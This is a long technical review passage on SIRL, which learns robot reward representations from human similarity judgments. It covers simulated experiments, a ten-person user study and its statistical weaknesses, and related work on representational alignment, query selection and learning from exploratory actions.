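How much harm this does depends on whether one person or several people supply the answers. The analysis here goes beyond the SIRL paper. For one person with fixed weights, the judgments follow the ordinary distance between the stretched features √a × d and √b × h. Complete answers would recover these features up to a similarity transformation. A linear head can undo the stretching as long as neither weight is zero, so nothing is lost in principle.

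In practice, an unequal weighting makes the weaker feature harder to learn. If b is a hundredth of a, height decides a triplet only when the two differences in laptop distance are nearly equal, which is rare among random triplets. An encoder trained on a few hundred answers might never learn height, and the owner would not discover this until a task depended on height.

Now suppose a housemate answers the same query and, unlike the owner, picks A and B. The owner's answer requires B to be farther from A than C is, by the margin m, and the housemate's answer requires C to be farther from A than B is, by the same margin, so no embedding satisfies both. Together, these two requirements add at least 2m to the triplet loss, and exactly 2m when the distances from A to B and from A to C differ by at most m. The other terms are zero if B and C are far enough apart.

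The result is a compromise that matches neither person's weights but keeps both features. An encoder that erased height and placed A and C at the same point could satisfy the owner's answer perfectly. With the housemate's answer included, erasing height gives a loss of at least 3m, compared with 2m for the compromise. Disagreement about weights can therefore preserve a feature that the encoder might have dropped if trained on one person's answers. It does not preserve a feature that only one member of a large group cares about, because the other answers outnumber that person's.

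Preference queries can also teach a shared representation when people want different things. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) treats a preference query as a triplet question with a hidden third item, the person's ideal, and assumes that the person prefers whichever option is closer to it. *One for All* (2022) assumes that people have different ideals but measure distance in the same way. Pooling their preferences then reduces the comparisons needed from each person from the order of d² to the order of d, where d is now the number of dimensions. Each person would need about that many anyway to reveal their own ideal. But the example of the owner and the housemate gives reason to doubt that people measure distance in the same way, so pooling preferences doesn't avoid the objection.

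Bobu and colleagues reply that similarity judgments draw on the whole range of tasks a person has in mind, whereas the reward for one task may ignore some features. If today's reward gives height a weight of zero, preference answers reveal nothing about height, however many the owner gives. Height should still have some weight in the owner's similarity judgments if the owner cares about it in other tasks, and any weight above zero is enough in principle to reveal it. They also suggest building the representation in rounds, using the current estimate of the important features to choose queries that isolate specific ones.

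This reply assumes that people judge similarity with all their tasks in mind, but psychologists have long doubted that similarity is so stable. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the dispute. Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that no single definition captures what makes things alike. Amos Tversky rejected the view that similarity is geometric distance in 1977, because people's judgments depend on context and can be asymmetric. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can predict judgments very well if the weight of each dimension can vary with context.

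Born and colleagues tested the effect of context on a large set of human judgments of photographs. One example used images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed distances picked the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, people picked the canoe. A model that adjusted its distances to the context image predicted people's choices up to 15% more accurately than one with fixed distances.

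Nosofsky's version is the least worrying for a robot, because context would only stretch the features, and a head can correct for that. But someone who answers similarity queries just after spilling coffee on a keyboard may give height almost no weight, and an encoder trained on those answers would barely represent height. Collecting answers on different days and in different situations would be a sensible precaution.

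### Learning from few examples

A reward head has to learn from a few dozen preference answers, so it matters whether human-like representations make learning from little data easier. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, analyze this as a problem of communication. A teacher sees a new object and describes its position to a student by answering triplet questions about objects they both know. The student disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of all triplets, so each answer has a probability ε of being wrong from the student's point of view. The number of answers needed then grows at least in proportion to

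1 / (1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε))

| Triplets on which student and teacher disagree | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 5.3 |
| 40% | 34 |
| 50% | no number is enough |
| 90% | 1.9 |

A student who knows that 90% of the answers are reversed can reverse them back, which explains the odd-looking last row. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between alignment and learning, with the worst learning at medium alignment.

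Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The models most aligned with people learned new image categories best from a few examples, and those with medium alignment tended to do worse than those with low alignment. Alignment explained about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example per category. The effect was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images in the similarity judgments. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is often sufficient for good learning but not necessary.

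The evidence has other limits. The models differed in many ways besides alignment, although the correlations accounted for their accuracy on the standard ImageNet test. The human judgments were pooled and may not represent any individual. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also assume tasks that people design or can easily solve, which suits household chores better than, say, protein folding. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) tests the causal claim more directly by comparing the same models on eight few-shot tasks before and after tuning them toward human similarity judgments. It reports that moving a model's representation toward human concepts can beat methods designed for few-shot learning.

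*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) provides the closest theoretical match to SIRL's frozen encoder. Its learner receives a fixed table of similarities between actions and learns only how good each action is. Under simplifying assumptions, such as equal similarity between all pairs of training examples, the learner's error grows steadily as the table departs from the human one. Errors in the similarities between familiar and new actions increase it more than errors among the familiar ones. The relationship is not U-shaped, probably because a learner with a fixed table cannot detect that its similarities are reversed.

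Wynn and colleagues then used similarities from language models for 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. The learner trained on 25 actions and judged the other 25. More human-like similarities led to better choices for nearly all of ten human values, including honesty and fairness. The exception was an action's difficulty, where more human-like similarities had no significant effect on the unseen actions. The researchers suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person. Human similarities also worked poorly for learning an arbitrary reward, the number of characters in the description. In the simulations, a learner with a badly misaligned representation did worse than a standard learner that used no similarities.

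Sharing one representation among several people may reduce the benefit. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) had machines teach 480 people to label items on a grid. A teacher that mislabeled 40% of the items but arranged them much as the student did was about as effective as a perfectly accurate teacher with a very different arrangement. But when simulated teachers chose one set of examples for a class whose students arranged the items differently, average accuracy fell quickly as the class grew and then leveled off. A robot that uses one encoder for a whole household might face a similar loss, although it could still train a separate reward head for each person.

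Measuring alignment with real people is difficult. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to human odd-one-out answers, with a linear map for each model, and generated artificial answers from one model at a time. They then fitted all 20 models to the artificial answers and checked which predicted them best. Even with millions of triplets, the model that had generated the answers was the best predictor less than 80% of the time, because the linear maps were flexible enough to make different representations look alike. A good fit after a linear map is therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents the world as people do. Transfer requires only that the person's features can be recovered, which researchers can check directly in a simulation because they chose the features themselves.

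## Experiments with simulated judges

Researchers can program a simulated judge with known features, have it answer the similarity queries, and then compare the encoder with those features. Bobu and colleagues did this for SIRL in 2023, using a small grid world and a simulated robot arm. The experiments are early and small, but they remain the most direct test of whether an encoder can learn the right features from similarity judgments.

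### A grid, an arm and a judge that makes no errors

In the grid world GridRobot, a robot carries a cup between opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid, past two obstacles and a laptop. A trajectory has nine states. The encoder receives 19 numbers, which are the two coordinates of each state and the cup's final angle. The angle can take seven values from −90° to 90°. The four true features are the distances to the three objects and the absolute value of the angle.

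This world is tiny. If the robot moves one cell at a time along rows and columns, it needs all nine states to reach the opposite corner, and only 70 paths connect the two. With seven angles, that makes 490 possible trajectories.

JacoRobot is the simulated arm from the earlier examples. It has seven joints and stands at a table with a laptop and a person nearby. Each trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers. The simulated judge's answers depend on the gripper's height above the table, its tilt away from upright, and its horizontal distances to the laptop and the person. The robot counts as closer to the person when it moves in front of them than when it moves at their side.

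The judge answers a similarity query by computing the four features of each trajectory and picking the two whose features are closest. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, in the order just given. Trajectory A is (0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.5), B is (0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5) and C is (0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5). The squared distance is 0.05 between A and B, 0.64 between A and C, and 0.69 between B and C, so the judge picks A and B. C matches A in everything except tilt, but in C the robot is carrying the mug almost on its side.

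For a preference query, the judge computes each trajectory's reward as a weighted sum of the same four features and picks the trajectory with the higher reward. The robot receives only the raw trajectories and the judge's answers, not the features or the reward.

SIRL's premise therefore holds by construction. The judge makes no mistakes and applies the same standard of similarity to every query, whereas people's standards can shift with context. The simulations show what the method can do under favorable conditions.

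### The competing encoders

Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with encoders that had the same architecture but were trained differently. Each encoder had two hidden layers and six outputs, with 128 units per hidden layer for the grid and 1,024 for the arm. The methods that use human answers all received the same number of answers before the test, from 100 to 1,000.

| Encoder | Training before the test | Answers per simulated person, out of 1,000 |
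|---|---|---|
| SIRL | Similarity answers | 1,000 |
| SIRL with pre-training | Reconstruction, then similarity answers | 1,000 |
| Variational autoencoder | Reconstruction | None |
| SinglePref | Preference answers from one person | 1,000 |
| MultiPref, 10 people | Preference answers from 10 people | 100 |
| MultiPref, 50 people | Preference answers from 50 people | 20 |
| Random | None | None |

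SinglePref learns from a hypothetical person who weighs all four features equally. This person's reward depends only on the sum of the features, so an encoder that keeps the sum and discards the four separate values can fit every answer. The encoder in the mug example failed in the same way when it kept only 2d + 4h. More answers from the same person would not correct the problem.

MultiPref trains a separate reward for each simulated person on top of shared first layers, which then serve as the encoder. The shared layers must support all of these rewards, which favors keeping the features separate. In principle, four people with sufficiently different weights would be enough, because four independent weighted sums determine four feature values. Going from 10 people to 50 adds variety that may be unnecessary and leaves each reward with a fifth as many answers to train on.

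The random network keeps its arbitrary initial weights. Because it is not trained on human answers, they can neither improve it nor introduce spurious correlations.

### Two measures of a good encoder

Feature prediction error measures how well a linear model can recover the true features from an embedding. Bobu and colleagues normalized the features so that none dominated because of its units. They froze each encoder and fitted a linear regression to 80% of a set of trajectories with known features. The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and true features on the remaining 20%. For example, a model that misses every normalized feature by 0.1 has an error of 0.01.

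This is a practical version of the first term in the alignment formula from their later survey. The second term, a penalty on length, makes no difference here because all the encoders have six outputs.

Test preference accuracy measures whether the encoder helps the robot learn rewards. The researchers drew 20 random reward functions, each with different weights on the four features, and generated preference queries for each one. They used 80% of the queries for training and 20% for testing. For each reward, they trained a new head on 10 to 190 preference answers. Accuracy is the share of test queries on which the learned reward is higher for the trajectory the judge preferred, averaged over the 20 rewards, and guessing gives 50%.

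The two measures can disagree because an embedding may hold a feature in a form that a head with two hidden layers can use but a linear model cannot. The encoders also stayed frozen for the first measure, while most could keep learning during the second.

### More answers, better features

In a simplified grid where the only features were distance from the laptop and the cup's angle, SIRL's embedding behaved as intended. The trajectories nearest in the embedding to one that stayed far from the laptop and held the cup on its side did the same but took different routes. The trajectories farthest from one that passed close to the laptop with a tilted cup included some that followed nearly the same route but held the cup upright and kept away from the laptop.

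With all four features, SIRL had a lower feature prediction error in the grid than every competitor, with or without autoencoder pre-training. It also had the lowest error on the arm once it was trained on enough answers, and there it did better without pre-training. Among the encoders trained on preferences in the grid, the 10-person version had the lowest error, and the 50-person version did worse than the random network. Bobu and colleagues suggest that SinglePref overfitted to the one person it was trained on and that the 50-person version had too few answers from each person. Users of preference-based methods have to choose how many people to include, whereas SIRL's similarity answers are not tied to any particular reward.

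The results for test preference accuracy depended much more on the environment:

| Answers used to train the encoder | GridRobot | JacoRobot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Each method does about as well as with more answers | SIRL is at chance; with pre-training it matches the autoencoder; preference-trained encoders are close to the random network |
| 500 | Little change | Both versions of SIRL begin to lead |
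| 1,000 | Both versions of SIRL lead, and pre-training helps | Both versions of SIRL lead, and pre-training hurts |

The paper plots these results as curves and gives no exact accuracies, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

SIRL fails on the arm with 100 similarity answers because its encoder can fit them all without learning the four features. The answers cover at most 300 of about 10,000 trajectories, while the encoder has roughly 3.1 million weights. The encoder is then frozen, so no number of preference answers can repair it. A robot that stopped collecting similarity answers too early would therefore do worse than one that had never collected any.

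Extra answers may have made little difference in the grid because it contains so few trajectories. If there are 490, the judge sees almost half of them in 100 queries, and sees each one about six times on average in 1,000 queries.

### Why an untrained network did so well

The random network often beat the encoders trained on preferences, a result Bobu and colleagues call surprising. They explain that preference training can pick up features that merely correlate with the training answers. An encoder with this bias can be a worse starting point for learning a new reward than an untrained one.

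When the robot learned the test rewards, each preference answer could adjust the random encoder's weights as well as the head's, so the baseline amounted to ordinary preference learning from raw trajectories, with no earlier training stage. The finding therefore means that learning what other simulated people wanted often made it harder to learn what the next one wanted. This is strong evidence against the assumption that learning enough rewards will also produce a good representation, at least with these small budgets.

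A random network can also be useful without any training. It mixes its inputs arbitrarily, but similar inputs still tend to produce similar outputs, so some information survives. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, measured how much survives in a different setting, simulated swarms of 24 simple robots that fall into collective patterns such as milling or dispersing. They turned each pattern into a small image. They then took three patterns at a time, two of the same type and one of another, and checked whether an encoder placed the matching pair closer together, a test that guessing would pass half the time.

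| Encoder | Robots with one sensor | Robots with two sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained random network | 69.1% | 61.4% |
| Five features written by experts | 84.7% | 67.5% |
| Self-supervised learning | 86.5% | 72.1% |
| Self-supervised learning, human labels and filtered data | 88.1% | 74.3% |

In the swarm experiment, the random network did better than guessing but was clearly the worst of the four. This doesn't contradict the SIRL result, because SIRL's random baseline learned from every preference answer, whereas the random network in the swarm experiment was never trained.

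Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, predicted real users' preferences for a robot's signals. For head movements, a random network tied for the highest test preference accuracy, but for videos and sounds it was less accurate than an encoder trained partly on what users had chosen to try out. Their random networks had 128 outputs, compared with six in SIRL and five in the swarm study, and a wider output probably preserves more of the input. A random baseline takes little compute, so any new method for learning representations should have to beat one.

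### Frozen encoders and autoencoder pre-training

Bobu and colleagues tried the encoders frozen and unfrozen, with and without autoencoder pre-training, and used the best version of each method in the main comparison. SIRL was the only method that did better with its encoder frozen.

This suggests that SIRL's embedding already contained most of the information needed to learn the new rewards and that the other embeddings did not. On the arm, freezing the embedding cuts the adjustable weights from about 4.2 million to 1.1 million, which leaves fewer ways to fit the answers by chance.

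Freezing the encoder also means that the heads for all 20 test rewards share it in SIRL. The other methods start from a common encoder but adjust a separate copy for each reward, so what the robot discovers about laptop distance while learning one reward does not help with the next.

SinglePref and MultiPref did better without autoencoder pre-training. SIRL benefited from it in the grid but not on the arm, where the autoencoder alone did very badly. Bobu and colleagues blame the arm's large and highly correlated input. The arm's start and goal positions alone involve 14 joint angles, and random pushes bend the path between them. An autoencoder with six outputs has to discard much of this, possibly including the distance to the laptop.

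A variational autoencoder is also only one kind of self-supervised learning, and newer methods may cope better with such inputs. The swarm study used a contrastive method, which learned to match cropped and rotated copies of the same image, and this was enough to outperform the experts' features. The poor result on the arm is evidence against using reconstruction as a first step for this kind of data, but it doesn't show whether self-supervised learning in general can help.

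### New weights on the same four features

The simulations show one kind of transfer, since SIRL's encoder was trained without any reward information and the same frozen encoder then supported 20 different reward functions.

The experiments tested new reward weightings, but not new tasks, features or robots. Each test reward was a linear combination of the four features that the judge had used to answer similarity queries. The type of scene stayed the same, and the test trajectories came from the same collection as the training trajectories. On the arm, 1,000 similarity queries would include about a quarter of that collection, so some test queries presented new pairs of movements from the training data.

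Nothing in SIRL's training leads its encoder to represent features the judge ignores, such as the elbow, and the encoder cannot learn them once frozen. Ordinary preference learning from raw trajectories could still learn them, given enough answers. A simulation with a fifth feature that appeared only in the test rewards would show how much SIRL loses in such a case, but the 2023 experiments did not include one.

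The linear rewards also favored the method, because they remain linear on a good embedding. A nonlinear reward would have been a harder test of both the encoder and the head.

The simulated arm also never acted on the learned rewards. Both measures use a fixed collection of trajectories, whereas a motion planner searches for whatever scores highest, including movements unlike any in the collection. A reward can therefore rank trajectories accurately in comparisons and still lead the robot to behave badly, as in the Reacher experiment by Tien and colleagues. SIRL's rewards may be less vulnerable to this, since the encoder should ignore many of the quantities that a planner could exploit, but this can't be confirmed from the reported accuracies. Bobu and colleagues claim only that the learned representations are better aligned with the true features than the alternatives are, not that they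 are perfectly aligned.

### Equal numbers of queries, unequal effort

SIRL, SinglePref and MultiPref received equal numbers of answers before the test. This is sensible for a simulation, but with real people it may favor SIRL. A similarity query shows three trajectories and a preference query shows two, so a person answering 1,000 similarity queries must watch 3,000 trajectories. In the same viewing time, they could answer 1,500 preference queries. An error-free similarity answer can also carry more information than a preference answer.

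The time per answer also varies widely. The contractors who compared short clips for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds. In the study by Dennler and colleagues, people took 27 seconds on average to pick their favorite of three robot signals. These studies used different material and neither timed similarity queries, but they show that the number of answers is a poor measure of the hours of work.

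The comparison with the random network is also unequal because the plots give both methods the same number of preference queries per reward but don't count the 1,000 similarity answers that only SIRL needs before the test. Spread over 20 rewards, those come to 50 per reward, so SIRL with 10 preference answers per reward should be compared with a random network that has 60. With 100 rewards, the difference would shrink to 10 answers per reward. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a good representation can take hundreds of queries and propose sharing the work among many people.

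Other kinds of human input may yield more data per minute than similarity queries. Mattson and Brown had a person sort swarm patterns into types instead. If 30 patterns fall into three types of ten, the 30 labels produce 2,700 triplets, because each of the 45 pairs within a type can be combined with any of the 20 patterns outside it. Showing the same patterns three at a time, with no repeats, would produce ten triplets. But sorting works only when behaviors fall into distinct types, and a feature such as a mug's distance from a laptop has no natural boundaries.

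The simulations also leave out the oldest alternative, hand-written features. They used the four true features to evaluate the encoders, but not as a baseline. A reward head that received these features directly would have only four weights to learn, and SIRL could at best match it. In practice, an engineer might omit one feature or add several irrelevant ones, and the experiments do not show how many such errors it would take for SIRL to perform better.

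The swarm study did include this comparison. Experts had designed five features for robots with one sensor, and on those robots self-supervised learning beat the experts' features by only 1.9 percentage points. With a second sensor, the lead grew to 4.6 points. Human labels and filtered data together added another 1.6 points with one sensor and 2.2 with two, but the study does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the filtering. Learned features had a larger advantage on the two-sensor robots, where the experts' knowledge fit less well, but most of that advantage came from self-supervised learning, without human labels.

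### No published replication

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the SIRL simulations or a study that uses SIRL as a baseline. Dennler and colleagues adopted test preference accuracy from SIRL and suggest combining their own method with similarity queries, but they compared their method only with random, pretrained and self-supervised encoders. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) cites SIRL as an example of learning a representation explicitly from human feedback, but its own encoder learns from triplets that express preferences. It takes this approach from RAPL, a method for camera images that *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) also presents.

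Later researchers have therefore kept the triplets and the two-stage design but changed the question that people answer. The evidence that similarity answers in particular train an encoder better than preference answers do still comes from one group, which tested them in two simulated environments with a judge that never made a mistake.

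## What happened when real people answered similarity queries

Unlike the simulated judge, people misjudge distances and lose concentration, so Bobu and colleagues ran a user study with ten participants to find out whether SIRL also works with human answers. It appears to be the only published test of this kind.

### Ten people and two features

The participants came from the campus community, were 20 to 28 years old and mostly had a technical background. They worked with the simulated arm in a simplified scene. The researchers removed the person near the table, which left two features: the gripper's height above the table and its horizontal distance to the laptop.

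Each participant first learned how the interface worked and what the two features were. The researchers also described wishes an owner might have, similar to those in the mug example, without favoring any. After some practice, each participant answered 100 similarity queries. The interface drew each trajectory as a line, and participants could rotate the scene and replay the movements.

In the second half, each participant received a scenario that implied a preference. In one, there is smoke in the kitchen, so the robot should stay high above the table. In another, the mug is also empty, so the robot should stay high and close to the laptop. The participant then answered 100 preference queries with the scenario in mind. Six of the ten participants had scenarios involving both features.

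Bobu and colleagues trained one shared encoder on all 1,000 similarity answers. They compared it with an untrained random network, which they considered the best realistic alternative from the simulations. For each participant, they trained a reward on 70 of the preference answers, tested it on the other 30, and repeated this for 50 different splits.

SIRL's embedding predicted the two features about twice as well as the random one (p < .0001). It also led to higher test preference accuracy in all three versions of the test:

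| Preference answers | People whose similarity answers trained the encoder | F(1, 18) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | All ten | 6.02 | .025 |
| Real, from a person left out of encoder training | The other nine | 4.75 | .043 |
| Simulated, for ten different rewards | All ten | 16.11 | < .001 |

The F statistic compares the difference between the two methods with the variation within each method. These values imply that the choice of method accounts for about 25%, 21% and 47% of the variation in accuracy, though the paper does not report these percentages. Bobu and colleagues describe the effect as much smaller than in the simulations.

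Mistakes in the preference answers explain part of this. Using simulated preferences slightly raised the accuracy of both methods, even though the encoder was still trained on real similarity answers. Wrong answers make training harder and distort the test results. Suppose one reward correctly predicts 90% of a participant's true preferences and another predicts 80%, but the participant gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The measured accuracies are then 82% and 74%, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.

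### What the left-out test says about newcomers

The result most relevant to a household robot concerns people left out of encoder training. It suggests that a new user can skip the similarity queries, give 70 preference answers and still get a better reward than the same answers would produce on top of a random network. Bobu and colleagues found the accuracy almost indistinguishable from that of the encoder trained on everyone. However, one person's answers made up only a tenth of the similarity data, so leaving them out was unlikely to change much.

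*Active Learning of Ordinal Embeddings* (Löffler, Zanca and colleagues, 2022) reports a harder test, a pilot study in which seven people judged the similarity of football scenes. A model trained on six people's answers did worse on the seventh person than a model trained on that person's own answers. In the main study, 18 other participants said they had looked for things as different as the direction of attack, the team's formation and the area of the field. SIRL's participants had less room to disagree because the researchers had told them all what mattered.

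The two findings are compatible because the football model had to match how heavily a person weighs each feature, whereas in SIRL each person's reward head learns those weights separately. The left-out test therefore supports transfer to new people who care about the same two features in different ways. It doesn't show whether transfer works for someone who cares about a feature the others ignored, such as the tilt of the mug.

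### Weaknesses in the design

Each participant had one score with SIRL and one with the random network, so the 20 scores form ten pairs. The reported F(1, 18) suggests that the analysis treated the scores as unrelated, because a paired analysis would give F(1, 9). *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested 12 people under every condition and reported F(1, 11), which is correct for a paired analysis.

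This probably did not create the result. Participants who answer consistently are likely to score higher with both encoders, and a paired analysis removes such differences between people, which usually makes a real effect easier to detect. The left-out result is the most fragile. Its F of 4.75 would fall below the paired cutoff of 5.12 if each person's two scores were uncorrelated, but a correlation of 0.1 would be enough to pass it if the scores were equally spread out. A bigger concern is that Bobu and colleagues ran three tests without correcting for their number. The standard correction lowers the significance cutoff from .05 to .017, and only the result with simulated preferences passes. All the scores with real preferences also depend on the same ten people's similarity answers, so another group might have produced a noticeably better or worse encoder.

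SIRL beat a random network, which shows that the similarity answers helped. The study can't show whether they helped more than an alternative would have, because it included no self-supervised encoder and no encoder trained on preferences. Both methods received 70 preference answers per participant, but SIRL also used 100 similarity answers from each. The left-out test is fairer in this respect because the newcomer put in the same effort for both methods.

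As in the simulations, the researchers did not test hand-written features, although 70 preference answers would probably have been plenty to learn weights for only two features. SIRL is meant for features that nobody has written down, but the study didn't include any such features.

Explaining the features to participants also created part of the internal representation that the study was supposed to measure, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they "almost 'engineered'" it. A participant who would normally have noticed the arm's posture had been told that height and laptop distance were what mattered. The preferences also came from assigned scenarios. The study therefore shows that people can convey two features through similarity answers once they know which features to use. It doesn't establish whether the answers also reveal what people care about without being told. Bobu and colleagues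 suggest a study with people who already live with a robot and have their own wishes for it.

SIRL's accuracy was slightly higher for the six participants whose scenarios involved both features. Bobu and colleagues take this as a hint that the encoder had entangled height and laptop distance, which would make it less useful to someone who cares about only one of them, but there were too few participants to confirm this.

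### Why the queries were hard to answer

Some participants found the display misleading and judged similarity differently depending on the viewpoint. Two paths at different heights can look identical from above, and a path over the laptop can look like one behind it when viewed from the side. Participants could rotate the scene, but they had to remember to do so and then keep track of three movements at once.

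Such errors can be systematic. If most people leave the camera where it starts, they all underestimate differences along the same line of sight, and collecting answers from more people will not average this out. Starting each query from a different angle or showing two views side by side might help.

Specialists find robot motions hard to compare too. *Motion Comparator* (2024) presents a visual tool for roboticists and attributes the difficulty to the motions' length, their spatial complexity, and the complicated relationships between them. The tool handles length mainly by laying time out in space, so a viewer doesn't have to remember the start of a movement while watching its end. SIRL's path lines work similarly, and Bobu and colleagues found that these lines made comparison easier. But a line that traces the gripper doesn't show the elbow or the tilt of the mug, so queries about those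 features would need a different display.

Other participants struggled to trade off height against distance from the laptop. In theory, this problem arises whenever two features compete. Better graphics can't solve it, and it would probably be more common in scenes with more features.

People took longer to answer some triplets than others. Bobu and colleagues suggest using response time to decide how much to trust each answer, and later researchers have developed a similar idea for preference queries. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices with response times to learn rewards from less data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) relies on a standard psychological model in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. The evidence tends to reach the threshold sooner when the preference is strong.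 If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, dividing by the response time in seconds gives 0.5 for choosing A after two seconds and 0.125 after eight. The average of this quantity over repeated answers reflects how strong the preference is, which a single choice cannot show.

Both papers concern preferences, so the idea may not apply directly to similarity queries. A slow answer could mean that the three trajectories are about equally different, or just that the participant spent time rotating the scene.

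### Choosing which movements to compare

SIRL draws its triplets at random, but researchers were actively selecting similarity queries well before it. *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information* (2015) chose triplets of objects by how useful the answers were likely to be. *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons* (Wilber, Kwak and Belongie, 2014) argued that researchers should study how to display triplets as well as how to select them.

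The football study used the scenes most similar to robot trajectories. Löffler and colleagues cut one German league match into 1,005 five-second scenes, each showing the movements of the players and the ball. A participant saw one scene, the anchor, and picked the most similar of eight others or skipped the query. Each choice implies seven comparisons, because the participant judged the chosen scene closer to the anchor than each of the other seven. An answer to a SIRL query implies two.

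To select scenes, the researchers adapted InfoTuple, an algorithm that looks for queries that are uncertain for the model but clear to the person. SIRL's question shows why both conditions matter. Suppose half of the encoders that fit the answers so far predict with certainty that trajectories A and B are most alike, and the other half predict A and C. The answer then provides 1 bit of information and eliminates half of the encoders. Suppose instead that every encoder gives each of the three pairs a probability of one third, because the trajectories are equally far apart. The answer is even less predictable, but it provides no information because it doesn't favor any encoder over another.

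The methods differed most in how often people skipped:

| How the program chose the eight scenes | Queries skipped | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 9.7 s |
| Closest to the anchor, in a fixed model | 22% | 10.4 s |
| Closest to the anchor, in a model updated after each answer | 25% | 11.2 s |
| InfoTuple | 50% | 9.5 s |

InfoTuple produced the most accurate models from the same number of answers, but participants skipped half of its queries. They also waited about six seconds for the program to compute each new query, and several complained. The response times are so similar that skipping looks like a better sign of a difficult query. SIRL has no option to skip, but its task may produce fewer confusing queries. Two of three trajectories are always the closest pair, while a football scene may have no good match.

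Human inconsistency limited what any selection method could achieve. When a query was repeated later, participants gave the same response only 50% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Individuals ranged from 25% to 75%. Tripling the number of answers raised the models' accuracy on unseen comparisons only marginally, to 73.7%. For the least consistent third of participants, models trained on their answers often did no better than a network trained only on raw distances between scenes.

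Recent work on videos has collected more answers instead of choosing which queries to ask. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) trained a video encoder on people's choices of the odd one out among three short videos of social situations. Participants were told to focus on what the people in the videos were doing, which guides them less than naming two features. Every pair of videos appeared in at least one triplet. That takes at least 6,634 triplets for the 200 training videos, but it would take almost 17 million for SIRL's 10,000 trajectories. A robot can't cover its trajectories this way, so it has more to gain from choosing queries well. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a method for choosing similarity queries about robot movements.

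### Easier rankings and preference queries

Researchers have made more progress on queries about which behavior is better. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the CMA-ES-IG method, and *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested it more fully. A person ranks a few robot behaviors from best to worst, and the robot uses the ranking to choose the next ones.

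CMA-ES-IG combines two older approaches. One chooses behaviors for information gain, which favors behaviors that are far apart but score equally under the current reward estimate. The rankings are informative, but the behaviors shown don't improve, so the person sees no sign that the robot is learning. The other approach, CMA-ES, samples new behaviors around those the person ranked highly. These improve over time but can become too similar to rank reliably. CMA-ES-IG draws a large sample in the same way as CMA-ES, groups it into one cluster for each behavior in the query, and shows the center of each cluster.

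In one study, 14 people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to express emotions. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the ease of use of CMA-ES-IG at 5.50, compared with 4.87 for CMA-ES (p = .016) and 5.13 for information gain (not significant). They also preferred CMA-ES-IG overall. These are self-reports, and the study could not measure how accurately the robots had learned participants' preferences. In simulation, information gain alone learned preferences more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with 4 or 8 features, but less accurately with 16 or 32. The method participants preferred may therefore be slightly less accurate for a robot with few features.

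CMA-ES-IG would not work unchanged for similarity queries. Three very different behaviors are easy to rank from best to worst, but if they are all equally different, nobody can say which two are most alike. A similarity query is easy when two trajectories are close together and the third is far away. CMA-ES-IG also assumes that behaviors far apart in its representation look different to people. The user study used representations from autoencoders. An encoder trained on similarity answers might fit that assumption better, though Dennler and colleagues did not test one.

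*Beyond Labels* (2026) also considers the person's effort. It weighs the information expected from a ranking or selection query against the mental work of answering it, but its queries are about words and images instead of robots.

Merker and colleagues' robot first learns from demonstrations and identifies the features that the person taught poorly. For its preference queries, it then selects pairs of trajectories that differ in those features and asks the person to focus on those features when comparing them. In the study with 12 people, this request made the queries easier to answer (p = .002) and improved the learned reward. But some participants felt constrained, and one was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

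A similar request could remove the trade-off from similarity queries. If the robot asked which two trajectories are most alike in height, people could ignore the distance to the laptop. But the robot would need a list of named features to ask about, and the numbers in SIRL's embedding have no names. Someone would first have to work out what those numbers represent or supply the features directly, and similarity queries were meant to avoid that work.

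## Learning from what users try out and ignore

Answering similarity queries is work that people must do before the robot does anything for them. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić looked for labels that people would produce anyway. Their method, Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions (CLEA), records which behaviors a person tries out and which they ignore while customizing a robot. It turns these records into triplets and trains an encoder on them with the same loss as SIRL.

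### Designing signals for a robot

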